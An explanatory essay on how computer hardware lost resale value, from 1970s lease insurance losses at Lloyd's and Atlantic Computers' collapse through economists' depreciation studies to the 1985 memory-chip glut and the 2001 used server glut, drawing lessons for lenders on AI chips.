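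IBM introduced a new generation of computers in 1977, and Lloyd's stopped writing the policies late that year. Most insured customers could not cancel for the first three years, so the claims came two or three years after the announcement. In January 1979 IBM announced the 4300 series, and the used market for the 370 collapsed, according to a later report by the trade news service Tech Monitor. The 4300 offered much more computing for the money, so most of the loss was again revaluation.

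IBM still had losses, even though it decided when to announce a new machine and what to charge for it. Large customers began renting its existing machines by the month instead of buying them, so IBM had to finance the machines itself and had a poor year. But it owed nothing to the insurers, who had no say in either decision.

Early in 1980, while claims were still coming in, Time's *Wrecks, fires and lawsuits* estimated the losses at about $340 million. The investors had unlimited liability for their share. Ian Findlay, who had just stepped down as chairman of Lloyd's, conceded in The Christian Science Monitor's *At Lloyd's of London, change buffets tradition* that the cover "looks like a somewhat nasty mistake". Schallheim and McConnell report early fears of losses as high as $600 million and an eventual settlement of about $250 million, after two years of litigation. *More historic claims*,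 from Lloyd's, gives the loss as $400 million.

### Itel

Itel was one of the best-known policyholders. Cohen's *Itel Corporation* explains how it built a large leasing business without paying for most of the machines itself. Outside investors put up 20% of a computer's price in return for the tax benefits, and lenders supplied the other 80%. The customer's rent repaid both. Itel earned a fee and kept an interest in the residual value, so its profit depended partly on the machine's value after the lease. By 1979 it had written $1.7 billion of leases, more than any company except IBM.

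Lloyd's covered the early lease cancellations, but in 1977 Itel took on a different risk. It hired National Semiconductor and Hitachi to build processors that customers could use in place of IBM's. Itel shipped more than 200 of these machines in 1978, at an operating profit of $73 million, and signed long-term contracts to buy more. Then customers heard rumours of IBM's 4300 and put off their orders. Hitachi agreed to deliver fewer machines, but National Semiconductor refused, and Itel's unsold stock, which the lease insurance did not cover, grew to about $45 million.

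Itel first reported a profit of $47.2 million for 1978, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Itel struggles to stay on its feet in technological storm*, but later cut the figure to $21.5 million because it had overestimated the residual values of its computers. More than half of the original profit had therefore depended on its estimate of future computer prices. The company lost $443.3 million in 1979.

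Itel was insured but could not collect quickly. By August 1980 it had claimed $21.5 million and Lloyd's had paid $8.4 million, though the claims might eventually exceed $250 million. Another lessor, Federal Leasing, was suing the underwriters for $27 million. They replied that Federal Leasing had not tried hard enough to reduce its losses. Itel, which owed $1.3 billion, filed for bankruptcy protection in January 1981.

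Itel blamed the restatement partly on poor documentation and "employee misconduct", and US regulators were to decide whether it had inflated the 1978 profit on purpose. Misconduct could explain some of the $25.7 million that the restatement cut from the 1978 result. Itel made a much larger loss in 1979 because it had promised to buy machines that IBM was about to make less valuable.

O.P.M. Leasing, another large lessor with Lloyd's cover, filed for bankruptcy two months after Itel, but its collapse is weak evidence about hardware values. From 1972 O.P.M. forged leases, pledged the same lease for several loans and borrowed against computers that did not exist, in a fraud that came to more than $200 million. Lenders would have lost money on the nonexistent computers even if IBM had never announced another machine.

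### Loans on IBM 3380 disk drives

In the 1980s, lenders took the same kind of risk without insurance. Hesh Wiener, publisher of *Computer & Communications Buyer*, described their position in about 1987, when the used price of IBM's original 3380 disk drives had crashed. A leasing company would borrow to buy a drive and pass the customer's rent to the lender each month. At the end of the lease, the leasing company still owed one large payment, called a balloon, often of $20,000 to $25,000, which it expected to cover by leasing out the drive again.

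In most of these loans, the lender had a claim on the drive but not on the leasing company's other assets. If the drive was worth less than the balloon payment, the leasing company could hand it over instead of making the payment. The lender had in effect granted a put option on the drive, with the balloon payment as the strike price. Any lender that can recover its money only from the hardware, including AI chips, grants the same kind of option.

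Used drives were now worth only $14,000 to $15,000. Leasing financiers estimated that between 10,000 and 20,000 drives had balloon payments due in 1987 or later. Before most of those payments were due, Wiener forecast likely losses of $50 million to $150 million or more. The shortfall on a single drive, roughly $5,000 to $10,000, is a more reliable figure because it came directly from used prices.

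The original 3380 disk drive stored 2.5 gigabytes. IBM was already selling a version with twice that capacity, and buyers expected one with three times as much. Jim Porter, who published reports on the disk industry, forecast that US sales of the original model would fall from 11,600 in 1986 to 3,700 in 1987. IBM itself may have been left with about 10,000 unsold 3380s at the end of 1986. IBM also needed an active used market, because customers who could sell their old drives found it easier to move to new ones.

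Customers paid their rent on time, so the loans looked sound to lenders until the balloon payments came due. Earlier results also misled lenders. When loans ended in 1985 and early 1986, the drives were worth much more than the balloons, but IBM had not yet replaced the product, so those results were a poor guide to what would happen when it did.

### Atlantic Computers

John Foulston and Vernon Davies founded Atlantic Computers in Britain in 1975. Most of its business came to depend on a contract called the Flexlease. In an account reported by Janice McGinn, former Atlantic marketing manager Barry Graham described the basic version as a five-year lease. After three years the customer could "flex", which meant exchanging the machine for equipment of equal or greater value. Many customers could also "walk", which meant returning the machine before the lease ended and paying no more rent. By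 the time Atlantic collapsed, most of its British leases ran for seven years, with a right to walk after five.

More than 120 banks and finance houses helped pay for the equipment. They could rely on customers' promises to pay rent for the whole term, while Atlantic separately promised customers that they could leave early. If a customer left a seven-year lease at £100,000 a year after five years, £200,000 of rent was still owed. Atlantic had to pay it, and received a five-year-old computer in return.

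Kane (1994) explains in *How B&C's Pounds 2bn was blown away* that Atlantic assumed the returned machine would be worth as much as the rent it had taken over. On that assumption, the liability cancelled out and did not appear in the accounts. But if the machine in the example fetched £50,000, Atlantic lost £150,000.

A right to leave early should make a lease more expensive, as Schallheim and McConnell's figures show. According to Graham, however, Atlantic charged about 10% less than the cost of an ordinary lease without these rights, and 15% less on the extended leases. It also based its costs on seven years of income, though the customer could leave after five. Graham thought the basic Flexlease could work if Atlantic estimated residual values accurately, and he blamed the extended leases and the company's extravagance. But his figures suggest that Atlantic charged too little for the risk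 from the start.

Growth could hide this for years. Atlantic could add the loss on an old machine to the rent for its replacement. According to Tech Monitor, David Page, a partner at the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, told a conference that most of the failed lessors had also recorded too much of their profit at the start of a lease. Suppose a company records a profit of £30,000 when it signs a lease, then a loss of £60,000 on the same lease five years later, so that each lease loses £30,000 overall. If the company signs 15% more leases each year, it will sign about twice as many leases in a year as come to an end, and the profits on the new leases will cover the losses on the old ones. When growth slows, they no longer will.

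In September 1988 the financial group British and Commonwealth (B&C) bought Atlantic for £408 million. Two months later an accounts clerk began entering Atlantic's leases into a database, which by April 1989 showed a liability of £111 million in Britain alone. Maitland Chambers' *Secretary of State for Trade & Industry v Andrew Russell Ashman* (1998), a summary of a later court case, puts the total found that month at about £150 million. Atlantic had neither disclosed any of this liability nor set money aside for it. The boards of Atlantic and B&C still approved their 1988 accounts without telling the auditors about it.

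B&C wrote off £550 million on Atlantic in April 1990 and put it into administration, a British insolvency procedure. Tech Monitor reported that the administrators estimated Atlantic owed £180 million under flex clauses and £70 million under walk clauses. B&C itself went into administration in June. It had other troubles, including £1.2 billion of borrowings in 1988 and a collection of businesses with little in common, but it could not survive the write-off.

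Customers had signed Flexleases to avoid being left with old machines. With Atlantic gone, they had no one to supply the promised upgrades, and a trade association advised them to keep paying the rent.

Government inspectors concluded that Atlantic had made no profit since 1975 and had misrepresented its liabilities while B&C was negotiating to buy it, according to The Independent's *John Gunn faces disqualification*. The Independent's *View from City Road* adds that the two founders deliberately deceived the auditors before Atlantic sold shares to the public. The prospectus put leases with walk options at only 5% of the business. The inspectors did not think B&C's leading directors had set out to defraud anyone, and in 1998 a judge found the charges against two of them unproved. The judge barred three other directors from running companies for six or seven years.

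Atlantic's leases created the liability that deception then hid. A sudden collapse in hardware prices played a smaller part than it had at Lloyd's. IBM's new AS/400 had lowered the value of its older System/38, but late in 1989 an Atlantic director told Tech Monitor that IBM's large 3090 mainframes were still holding their value well. He had a reason to sound confident, but Graham also said after Atlantic collapsed that residual values had recently been higher than expected. Atlantic had promised customers more than ageing computers could normally bring in, so it could fail even without an unusually bad market.

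Some customers gave up leasing after the collapse, while others turned to the manufacturers' own leasing companies. An analyst at the consultancy Gartner estimated that IBM held 65% of new mainframe leases. Much of the risk that the machines would lose value had returned to IBM, which decided when to replace them.

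## What used prices show about mainframes and personal computers

Lessors, insurers and lenders lost money on IBM equipment because they misjudged its resale value. Economists later measured resale prices, mostly from guides that dealers used to price old machines. They agree fairly closely on how much value a computer lost in a year, but less on why it lost value.

### Comparing machines of different power

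Measuring revaluation requires knowing what new machines of equal power cost from year to year. Gordon (1990), in *Computer Processors and Peripherals*, explains why the "matched model" method, which compares the price of the same model in two successive years, fails for computers. Much of the price fall comes from new models, which have no match in the year before. Makers may also leave the price of an old model unchanged and let its sales dwindle.

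A hedonic price index treats a computer as a bundle of features instead. The economist collects prices and specifications for many models and estimates an equation such as:

log(price) = a + b × log(speed) + c × log(memory) + d

Here d has a different value for each year and shows how the price of a machine with a given speed and memory changes over time. Suppose doubling both speed and memory normally doubles the price. If a new model offers twice as much of each for last year's price, the price of a machine with the same speed and memory as last year's has halved.

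Gordon built an index of this kind for new mainframe and minicomputer processors. It falls from 133,666 in 1951 to 100 in 1984, so processing power that cost $1 million in 1951 cost about $750 in 1984. He gives the fall as 21.8% a year, but that is a logarithmic rate, equal to an ordinary yearly fall of about 19.6%. The 1951 figure depends on a single machine, the UNIVAC I. If the index starts in 1954 instead, the ordinary yearly fall is about 17.6%.

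The US national accounts did not reflect this fall for decades. Until December 1985, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) assumed that computer prices never changed. When Gordon was writing, the BEA still assumed this for the years before 1969.

### IBM mainframes, 1970 to 1986

Oliner (1993), in *Constant-Quality Price Change, Depreciation, and Retirement of Mainframe Computers*, collected 1,905 asking prices from late 1970 to late 1986 for 52 IBM mainframe models. The prices came from the *Computer Price Guide*, a used-computer dealer's quarterly.

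The guide didn't list the ages of individual machines because buyers did not care about them. IBM would maintain any unit in good condition for the same monthly fee, so a 360/30 from 1965 and one from 1967 sold for the same price. Oliner therefore counted a model's age from the date IBM first shipped it. By that measure, a 360/30 that a leasing company bought new in 1968 was already three years old.

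On any given date, each extra year of model age lowered the price by about 29%. Older models were cheaper partly because they were slower and had less memory. Among models with the same speed and memory, each year of age lowered the price by about 16%.

An owner's loss in a year differs from both figures. The machine's speed and memory stay the same, so it loses the 16% for age and also loses value as the price of equal computing power falls. Oliner estimates that this price fell about 20% a year between 1973 and 1986. Together, these declines leave the machine with 0.84 × 0.80 = 67% of its value after a year, a loss of about a third. This result is approximate because it combines estimates from different subsets of his data.

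A machine also took a one-time loss in value when it stopped being new. The guide reported that few users would consider a used machine unless it cost at least 12% to 15% less than IBM's list price. A new machine usually earned its buyer an investment tax credit, and IBM offered a year of free maintenance with it. When Congress abolished the credit in 1986, the guide forecast that the gap would narrow.

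Prices did not always adjust at once when better technology arrived. Oliner compared models with the densest memory chips of their day to older designs of equal power that IBM was still making. On the used market, the models with the newer chips sold for about 11% less. Buyers may have paid extra for older designs because they already had the software and knew the machines, or IBM may have priced new models low to attract customers. Used prices can therefore understate how much value old machines will lose for a while after a new generation appears.

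To estimate how long mainframes stayed in use, Oliner turned to the research firm International Data Corporation, which had counted the installed machines of 14 models. He assumed that nobody scrapped a model while IBM was still shipping it, and treated every later drop in the count as retirements. The average life was about 6.5 years, but it shortened with each family:

| IBM family | Average service life |
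|---|---|
| 360 | about 8.75 years |
| 370 | about 6 years |
| 30XX, shipped from 1978 | about 5.5 years |

The 30XX figure is partly an assumption, because 30% of those machines were still in service when the data ended in 1986. Oliner also found that prices fell faster with age in later years, which fits the shorter lives. Market participants at the time blamed growing competition, which made manufacturers release new products sooner.

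More than 40% of IBM's System/360 mainframes were still in use after ten years, which supports the leasing companies' use of a ten-year life as a forecast of how long the machines would run. But a machine that loses a third of its value each year is worth only about 30% of its original price after three years, when the companies still valued it at 73% on their depreciation schedules.

### Why personal computers lost value

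Mainframes made up about 97% of American buyers' spending on computers in 1969 but only 46% by 1984, according to figures that Gordon reproduces. In 1984 the average mainframe cost $968,000 and the average microcomputer $3,690.

Geske and colleagues linked the used price of each PC to the price of the same model when new. Their 3,112 observations cover Compaq and Gateway machines that dealers resold between 1990 and 2001. The median price was $2,490 new and $333 used. On average, a PC had lost 77% of its original price by the time a dealer resold it, or 45% for each year of age. They divided the loss by cause:

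| Cause | Loss by the time of resale | Loss per year of age |
|---|---|---|
| New machines of equal power became cheaper (revaluation) | 66% | 32% |
| The PC fell behind current technology (obsolescence) | 28% | 8% |
| The PC stopped being new | 21% | one-off |
| Age itself | 7% | 3% |

The losses compound, so they do not add up to 77%. Compounding them does not give exactly 77% either, because they are averages over many machines.

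Age seems to have little effect on price here only because Geske and colleagues measured obsolescence directly, by comparing each PC's speed, memory, disk and processor with those of current machines. When they left out those comparisons, PCs appeared to lose between 15% and 25% of their value with each year of age. An economist who knew only the machines' ages could easily have concluded that they were losing value because they were wearing out.

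Being one processor generation behind the newest had almost no effect on a PC's price. Being two generations behind lowered the price by about 37%. Geske and colleagues describe this drop as almost half, but their estimate is in logarithms and converts to the smaller figure. Being three or four generations behind lowered the price by about 70%. These drops are in addition to the fall in the price of a given amount of computing power.

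Processors therefore tended to become obsolete late, and then quickly. Intel's 80386 came out in the mid-1980s but was not much affected by obsolescence until 1993. The 80486 was not much affected until 1998, and the first Pentium until 1999. An owner who looked only at a processor's first few years would have seen little sign of its later obsolescence.

Software was the main reason personal computers became obsolete. Geske and colleagues point out that microwave ovens have also become cheaper, but an old one still works because it needs only electricity, which has not changed. A new program that needs a 400 MHz computer will not run well on two 200 MHz ones. Where owners can divide work among several old machines, those machines should lose less value to obsolescence.

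The 21% loss when a PC stopped being new is the least certain of the four. Geske and colleagues attribute it to the costs of installation and resale, and to the value of choosing one's own configuration. Dunn and colleagues suggest that comparing used prices with list prices may exaggerate the loss, if shops sold new PCs below list price. They therefore left list prices out of their own study.

The study used the same price guide, published by Orion Research, and collected 12,896 prices of desktop PCs from Compaq, Dell, IBM and Packard Bell between 1985 and 2002. A PC lost about half its remaining value each year. The estimate stayed between 47% and 52% under different forms of the regression and different ranges of years. In the main version, with no general inflation, a PC kept 62.5% of its value after one year, 33.5% after two and 16% after three.

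The yearly loss in that series grows from about 38% to 46% and then 52%, which resembles the pattern in Whelan's model. But Dunn and colleagues had to make an assumption about when owners retired their PCs, and some of the acceleration comes from that assumption.

They were less sure how to divide the loss. Their own data gave 33% a year for revaluation and 22% for ageing. When they substituted the BEA's price index, which fell by only 21.5% a year, the estimate for ageing rose to about 35% and the total hardly changed. Ageing in their study includes obsolescence and retirement, which explains much of the gap between their 22% and the 3% that Geske and colleagues attribute to age itself.

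### After hardware progress slowed

If revaluation causes most of the loss, computers should hold their value better when the prices of new ones fall more slowly. *Time Variation in Rates of Depreciation and Price Change for Personal Computers*, a preliminary draft by Byrne, Dunn and Pinto (2016), extended the PC data to 2014 and added laptops and tablets. Its sample includes more than 37,000 desktop prices.

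The price of a given amount of desktop computing power fell by about 39% a year between 1985 and 2002, and by about 14% a year between 2003 and 2014. Desktops lost about another 13% a year from ageing in both periods. Together, these rates imply that a desktop lost 47% of its value a year in the earlier period and 25% in the later one. After three years, a $1,000 machine would have been worth about $150 at the earlier rate and $415 at the later one.

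The table compares these results with those for mainframes and the two earlier PC studies. Most of the totals come from compounding the two rates.

| Machines and years | Yearly fall in the price of equal power | Further yearly loss | Total yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM mainframes, 1970 to 1986 | 20% | 16% | 33% |
| Compaq and Gateway PCs, 1990 to 2001 | 32% | 18% | 45% |
| Desktops from four makers, 1985 to 2002 | 33% | 22% | 48% |
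| Desktops in the 2016 draft, 1985 to 2002 | 39% | 13% | 47% |
| Desktops in the 2016 draft, 2003 to 2014 | 14% | 13% | 25% |
| Laptops, 2001 to 2014 | 18% | 10% | 26% |
| Tablets, 2007 to 2014 | 18% | 13% | 28% |

Only the row for desktops from four makers includes retired machines, and the 18% for Compaq and Gateway PCs includes the one-off loss. Even so, the totals for PCs before 2003 differ by only a few percentage points.

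The evidence that slower progress also slows obsolescence, as Geske and colleagues expected, is weaker. Byrne and colleagues estimated both rates by decade for desktops:

| Period | Yearly fall in the price of equal power | Yearly loss from ageing |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 to 1994 | 34% | 8% |
| 1995 to 2004 | 38% | 16% |
| 2005 to 2014 | 12% | 14% |

After 2004, the decline in prices slowed by two-thirds, but the loss from ageing fell by only two percentage points. That loss had been lowest in the first decade, when hardware was improving fast. Byrne and colleagues report that the price decline and the loss from ageing slowed together, though they call the change in ageing "fairly modest".

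Recessions made more difference. Desktops lost about 6% a year from ageing in the periods around recessions, compared with 15.5% at other times. The price of equal power fell at much the same rate in both. The lower ageing rate means that the discount for an older model grows more slowly, not that used prices rise in a recession. Byrne and colleagues suggest that companies may put off investment when their future is uncertain.

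Hedonic estimates also depend on choosing the right features, which became harder once processor clock speeds levelled off in the 2000s while performance kept rising. For machines with published test scores, Byrne and colleagues ran the regression with and without the scores. Including them raised the estimated price fall from 19% to 27% a year and lowered the estimated loss from ageing from 19% to 10% a year. The combined decline was about 34% a year in both cases.

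### What asking prices and surviving machines hide

Oliner had no record of actual sales. His data are the prices dealers asked of customers who wanted a machine immediately. If dealers gave the same percentage discount on every model, his prices are too high but his yearly depreciation rates are still correct. If they discounted older models more heavily, the machines lost value faster than his rates show.

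For most of the period, the PC guide averaged the prices of machines that dealers sold within 30 days. It left out machines that took longer to sell, which were probably overpriced or unwanted. The guide gave retail prices, but an owner who sells to a dealer receives the wholesale price. Dunn and colleagues repeated their analysis with wholesale prices and found almost the same yearly loss, so the dealer's margin lowers what an owner receives but hardly affects how fast the machine loses value.

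They also checked whether buyers paid too little because they feared hidden faults. If so, prices for machines that dealers judged to be in excellent condition should have fallen at a different rate with age, but they did not. Faults in a PC are easy to find, so this result may not hold for hardware that is harder to test.

None of the guides recorded how many machines sold at the listed price, so a lender cannot use them to estimate what thousands of repossessed machines would fetch if they were all sold at once.

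The largest distortion in used prices is that they leave out machines nobody wants anymore. In Dunn and colleagues' data, six-and-a-half-year-old PCs still in use were worth 56% as much as new ones with the same features. But under their assumptions about retirement, only about 27% of the original machines were left by then. Counting the rest as worthless lowers the average for all the original machines to about 15%.

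That correction depends on knowing when owners retire their machines, and Dunn and colleagues admit that they had little evidence on this. An industry analyst had said that large firms replaced PCs every four years, but Dunn and colleagues assumed an average life of five because many PCs probably moved on to less demanding work. Oliner had better data on retirements, but he too gave retired mainframes a value of zero. As he notes, that is wrong if American companies sold them abroad or to consumers, and his estimates would then overstate the loss.

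Byrne and colleagues did not correct for retirement. They also dropped models aged nine years or more, and the lowest 5% of prices for each type, brand and age, which looked like sales for scrap. For both reasons, the 25% loss for recent desktops probably understates the average loss for all the machines that companies bought.

### Tax and national-accounts lives

The US tax rules in force in 2003 let businesses deduct the cost of a computer over five years. They could deduct 20% in the first tax year, which counted as half a year, then 32% in the second and about 19% in the third. Dunn and colleagues found that, with no inflation, these deductions matched a PC's actual loss of value very closely. For every $100 spent on PCs, the deductions had a present value of $93.00, compared with $92.90 for deductions that exactly followed the loss. With 4% inflation, the gap widened to $86.10 versus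 $92.30 because the rules did not adjust for rising prices.

The five-year life worked for tax purposes because the deductions were concentrated in the early years. A company that used straight-line depreciation over the same five years would still have valued a PC at 60% of its cost after two years, when the machine was worth about a third of its original price.

By the later 2000s the same tax schedule would have been too fast. It leaves about 29% of the cost after two and a half years of use, while a desktop that loses 25% of its value each year keeps about 49% over the same period. Counting retired machines would narrow that gap but probably not close it.

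The depreciation estimates in the national accounts had a weaker basis. When Oliner was writing, the depreciation rate economists most commonly cited for office and computing equipment, 27.3% a year, came entirely from the prices of Royal typewriters. Until December 1991, the BEA assumed that all such equipment lasted eight years on average. It then shortened this to seven years for purchases after 1977. Oliner's mainframe data suggested that the life should have been even shorter by then.

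He also compared the BEA's schedule with his own estimates, which count retired machines as worthless:

| Years after purchase | BEA, seven-year life | Oliner's estimate, all causes | Oliner's estimate, ageing and retirement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 78% | 95% |
| 3 | 47% | 46% | 70% |
| 5 | 21% | 18% | 35% |
| 7 | 5% | 4% | 12% |

The BEA's schedule measured the total loss almost exactly, but using it counted the price fall twice, the same error the BEA made with PCs until December 2003. The BEA should have used the slower schedule in the last column. Oliner estimated that the double counting made the official stock of office and computing equipment in 1990 about 21% too small.

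When the BEA corrected its figures for PCs, it lowered the yearly depreciation rate from 39% to 34%, based on early results from Dunn and colleagues. That rate covers only ageing and retirement, and the BEA combines it with a price index that had been falling by 21.5% a year. Together they imply that a PC lost about 48% of its value each year, well above 34%.

Byrne and colleagues object that in 2016 the standard sources still used a constant depreciation rate based on 1990s data, and that this made the official stock of computers shrink too much. But by their estimates, the rate at which computers lost value from ageing changed little after 2004, except around recessions. The price of new machines changed most, and the BEA tracks that separately. A company that sets a depreciation schedule in advance has to guess how that price will change.

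## Memory chips, the 2001 server glut and old chip factories

Computer hardware can lose value because newer hardware is better or because more is for sale than buyers want. A loss caused by better technology is permanent, but one caused by oversupply can shrink once demand recovers or producers close, provided the owner doesn't have to sell at the bottom. Both causes contributed to the memory-chip slump of 1985, while oversupply mattered more in the internet bust of 2001.

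### The memory-chip slump of 1985

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) chips hold the data a computer is working on. One company's DRAM chip is almost perfectly interchangeable with another's, so producers compete mainly on price. Irwin (1996) reports in *Trade Policies and the Semiconductor Industry* that a 64K chip, which stores about 64,000 bits, cost roughly $3.00 in early 1984 and $0.75 by mid-1985. The price of the newer 256K chip fell from $31 to $3 over the same period.

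New chip generations explain part of this. A 256K chip holds four times as much as a 64K chip. In early 1984 it cost ten times as much, so memory was still cheaper on the older chip. By mid-1985 it cost four times as much, so the two cost the same per bit. Irwin calls this a key transition, because customers then move to the new chip and investments specific to the old one lose their value. A producer that isn't ready with the new chip can lose its sales within months.

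Prices also fell much faster than usual. Memory had typically become 30% to 40% cheaper per bit each year. If the 64K chip's price had fallen 35% a year, it would have been about $1.70 by mid-1985. It fell to $0.75 instead, and the difference is a rough measure of the glut. This comparison is less reliable for the 256K chip, because a new chip's price normally falls steeply as factories learn to make it with fewer defects.

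The glut in memory chips followed a boom in microcomputers. American shipments of microcomputers grew fivefold between 1981 and 1984, then fell 8% in 1985. The US International Trade Commission (USITC) found that American use of 64K chips rose from 45 million in 1982 to 287 million in 1984. In the first quarter of 1985, use was 59 million, the same as a year earlier and about 22% below the quarterly average for the rest of 1984. Meanwhile, factories planned during the boom were starting production. According to Irwin, the American firms that sold chips to others used over 70% of their capacity in 1984 and under 45% in 1985.

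Producers did not cut output much in response. *Forward Pricing versus Fair Value* (Flamm, 1993) explains why continuing to produce can be rational. Suppose a chip costs $0.50 in materials and labour, and its share of the factory and research costs is another $1.00. At a price of $0.75, the maker loses $0.75 on each chip, but if it stops production it loses the whole $1.00, because it has already spent that money. The same reasoning keeps an old computer in service as long as it earns more than its running cost. By producing more, a chip maker also learns how to get more working chips from each slice of silicon, which lowers its later costs.

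Delays made the problem worse. According to Flamm, a new chip factory took a year or more to get running, while a new generation of DRAM arrived about every three years. A company therefore had to invest before it knew what demand would be, and had little time to earn the money back.

American producers blamed Japanese companies for selling below cost. Japanese chipmakers spent about 28% of their sales on new plant and equipment between 1978 and 1985, compared with 16% for American ones, and their close ties to banks helped them keep investing through slumps. But Irwin points out that prices can collapse without anyone trying to drive out rivals, and that Japanese firms suffered similar losses and layoffs. He cites a US government estimate that weaker overall demand caused three-quarters of the fall in American chip companies' revenue in 1985, and lost market share caused the rest.

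When prices fell, chipmakers bore much of the loss on chips that others had already bought or ordered. According to USITC, price protection let authorised distributors match falling prices without taking the full loss on stock they had bought at higher prices. Most contracts with computer makers also let them renegotiate if the market price fell.

### Why Intel left, and what happened to prices afterwards

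Intel sold its first commercial DRAM chip in 1970, but by 1985 DRAM made up less than 5% of its business. In a farewell letter quoted in TrendForce's *Intel and Memory* (2026), the company said that with 256K chips selling for less than $3, it was unlikely to earn enough on denser ones either. Japanese rivals also got up to 40% more working chips from each slice of silicon. Intel therefore faced both low market prices and higher costs than its competitors, and a recovery in demand would have fixed only the low prices.

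KG's *Letter #15* reproduces Intel's letter to shareholders for 1986, in which its leaders said they had built up overheads for a $2 billion to $3 billion business and ended up with one half that size. In 1984 Intel had spent $388 million on plant and equipment, up 168% in a year. Over the next two years it closed eight of its older, smaller plants and cut 7,200 jobs. It kept making another type of memory chip, the EPROM, in which it led the market. Intel also reported that its customers had ordered heavily during the shortage and then had too much stock, so the earlier orders had been larger than their actual need for chips.

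By the end of 1985, Texas Instruments and Micron were the only large American producers still making DRAM for sale. Those that had left missed a sharp recovery in prices. Tedium (2016) reports that the 256K chip rose from $2.95 at the beginning of 1988 to $12.45, and stayed there for nearly a year. The price rose because computer demand had recovered and a 1986 trade agreement had set minimum prices for Japanese memory chips sold in the United States.

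The rebound helps separate the effect of the glut from that of better technology. Chips were scarce in both early 1984 and 1988, so comparing prices from those two periods leaves out most of the glut's effect. Between the two shortages, the price of the 256K chip fell from $31 to $12.45, or about 20% a year. The minimum prices probably kept the 1988 price up, so technology alone might have lowered it more. Even so, the fall was far smaller than the 90% that the chip lost in little more than a year. Owners who had to sell 256K chips in mid-1985 took the whole loss, but they would have recovered a large part of it if they could have waited until 1988.

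### Used servers and routers in 2001

During the internet boom of the late 1990s, companies bought servers and network equipment faster than they could use them. The trade magazine CIO reported in 2002 that firms had bought a server for every application, plus backups in case computers failed at the start of 2000. One start-up, MicroCast, earned $880,000 in revenue between 1999 and 2000, then went bankrupt, leaving hardware valued at $40 million.

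When such companies failed, their creditors sold the equipment. DQ India's *Tech Backwash*, reprinted from *BusinessWeek*, reports on an auction at ZipLink, an internet wholesaler that closed in February 2001. The company's equipment had cost more than $30 million, and some of it was less than a year old and still in its shipping crates. The table shows one price from that auction, the usual refurbished price of the same router, and two prices from CIO. The price for the Sun storage system is a broker's asking price, so it may have sold for less.

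| Equipment | Price new | Used price | Used price as a share of new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco 7500 router, refurbished | $150,000 | $11,000 | 7% |
| Cisco 7500 router, ZipLink auction | $150,000 | $1,850 | 1% |
| Sun T3 storage system, unopened | $55,000 | $17,500 | 32% |
| Dell file server | $10,000 | $3,000 | 30% |

The Sun system is the clearest evidence of a glut, because nobody had used it. The router's prices are harder to interpret. Even refurbished by a dealer, it was priced 93% below list, but customers may not have paid the full list price when it was new. The auction price was 83% below the refurbished price, partly because a bankrupt company's creditors wanted a quick sale.

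Cisco's rules also lowered what buyers would pay for used routers. It did not let owners transfer a router's software, so the next user needed a new licence. One buyer told CIO that Cisco asked for up to $6,000 to inspect each used machine before supporting it, and up to $3,150 a year for software. Those charges were for other models, but at the same rates the ZipLink router would have cost up to $9,150 more in the first year, for a total of $11,000, the same as the refurbished price. Its low price may therefore have partly reflected the cost of making it usable.

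*Relicensing as a Secondary Market Strategy* (Oraiopoulos, Ferguson and Toktay, 2007) models a manufacturer's choice of relicensing fee. A high fee protects sales of new machines from cheap used ones. It also lowers resale values, so buyers who think ahead will pay less for a new machine. In the model, a manufacturer with no direct rival should leave the used market open if its buyers think ahead in this way and refurbishing is cheap. If buyers ignore resale value, closing the market is profitable in many more cases. Anyone estimating a machine's residual value therefore needs to know the manufacturer's licence and support terms as well as the pace of technical progress.

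Used equipment now competed with new products. DQ India reports that hundreds of Sun servers from failed internet companies were auctioned in six months, and that much of the equipment on sale was new or one generation old. In CIO's survey of 187 technology managers, 77% were buying used equipment. Lower cost was the main reason for 41% of them, while 30% said that new equipment did not perform well enough to justify its price. This suggests that most of the machines were cheap because so many were for sale at once, rather than because they were obsolete.

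Philip Dawson of the consultancy META Group forecast in Datamation that used servers would lose 35% to 40% of their value a year, up from about 25%. A $10,000 server would then be worth $2,200 to $2,700 after three years, instead of about $4,200. Dawson expected faster depreciation because buyers had more bargaining power and servers from different makers were becoming easier to substitute for each other. This easier substitution would continue to hold down prices after the surplus had gone, and he did not expect hardware prices to recover with the economy. Unlike memory chips in 1988, used servers also faced steady competition from faster new models, so an owner who waited for the glut to end would have had an older machine to sell.

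### Cisco's inventory charge

Cisco also had too much equipment of its own. Cisco (2001) explained in its annual report that it had stocked up on parts, and committed to buying more, because they had been in short supply. Then demand for its products fell suddenly. In April 2001 Cisco warned of an extra charge of about $2.5 billion for excess inventory, and it recorded $2.25 billion for the quarter.

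Inventory is what a company holds to sell or to build into products. The company expects to sell it soon, so inventory stays in the accounts at cost until then and does not depreciate on a schedule. If the company no longer expects to recover that cost, it has to record the loss at once. A router that a customer uses in its own network is equipment, which the customer depreciates and has to write down only if it fails the US impairment test.

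Suppose Cisco and a telephone company each hold a router with a book value of $50,000, and the market price drops to $10,000. The economic depreciation is the same for both, but the accounting can differ. If Cisco can only sell its router for $10,000, it has to write off about $40,000. The telephone company can keep the full $50,000 on its books if it expects the network to bring in more than that.

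Part of Cisco's charge was for goods it did not yet own. By late July 2001 it had used $572 million of the amount set aside: $329 million related to settling its commitments to suppliers, $105 million to stock it scrapped, $89 million to stock it sold and $49 million to stock it used after all. Cisco reversed $187 million of the charge in the next quarter because it settled with suppliers for less than expected and found uses for some of the parts.

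The inventory charge therefore measures how badly Cisco had misjudged demand, and is little evidence of how fast routers in use lost value. Cisco took a separate charge of $141 million, about a sixteenth as large, for property and equipment it had disposed of or removed from its operations, including computers, furniture and improvements to leased buildings. An AI chip maker can take an inventory charge long before its customers write down the chips they already use.

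### Chip factories that outlast their depreciation

Chipmaking equipment can continue to generate revenue long after its owner has fully depreciated it. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips designed by others, depreciates its production machinery over five years or less. In 2024, 31% of its revenue from finished silicon wafers still came from processes older than its 7-nanometre generation, nearly all of which it had introduced by 2015. It has added equipment for some of these processes since then, so not all of that revenue came from fully depreciated machines.

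Old manufacturing processes stay in use because many products do not need newer ones. A chip that controls a car window or a power supply gains little from smaller transistors, and moving it to a new process means paying for a new design and new tests. Memory customers, by contrast, buy by the bit and switch as soon as a new generation makes bits cheaper. How long a chip factory stays profitable therefore depends on what it makes as well as on the age of its machines.

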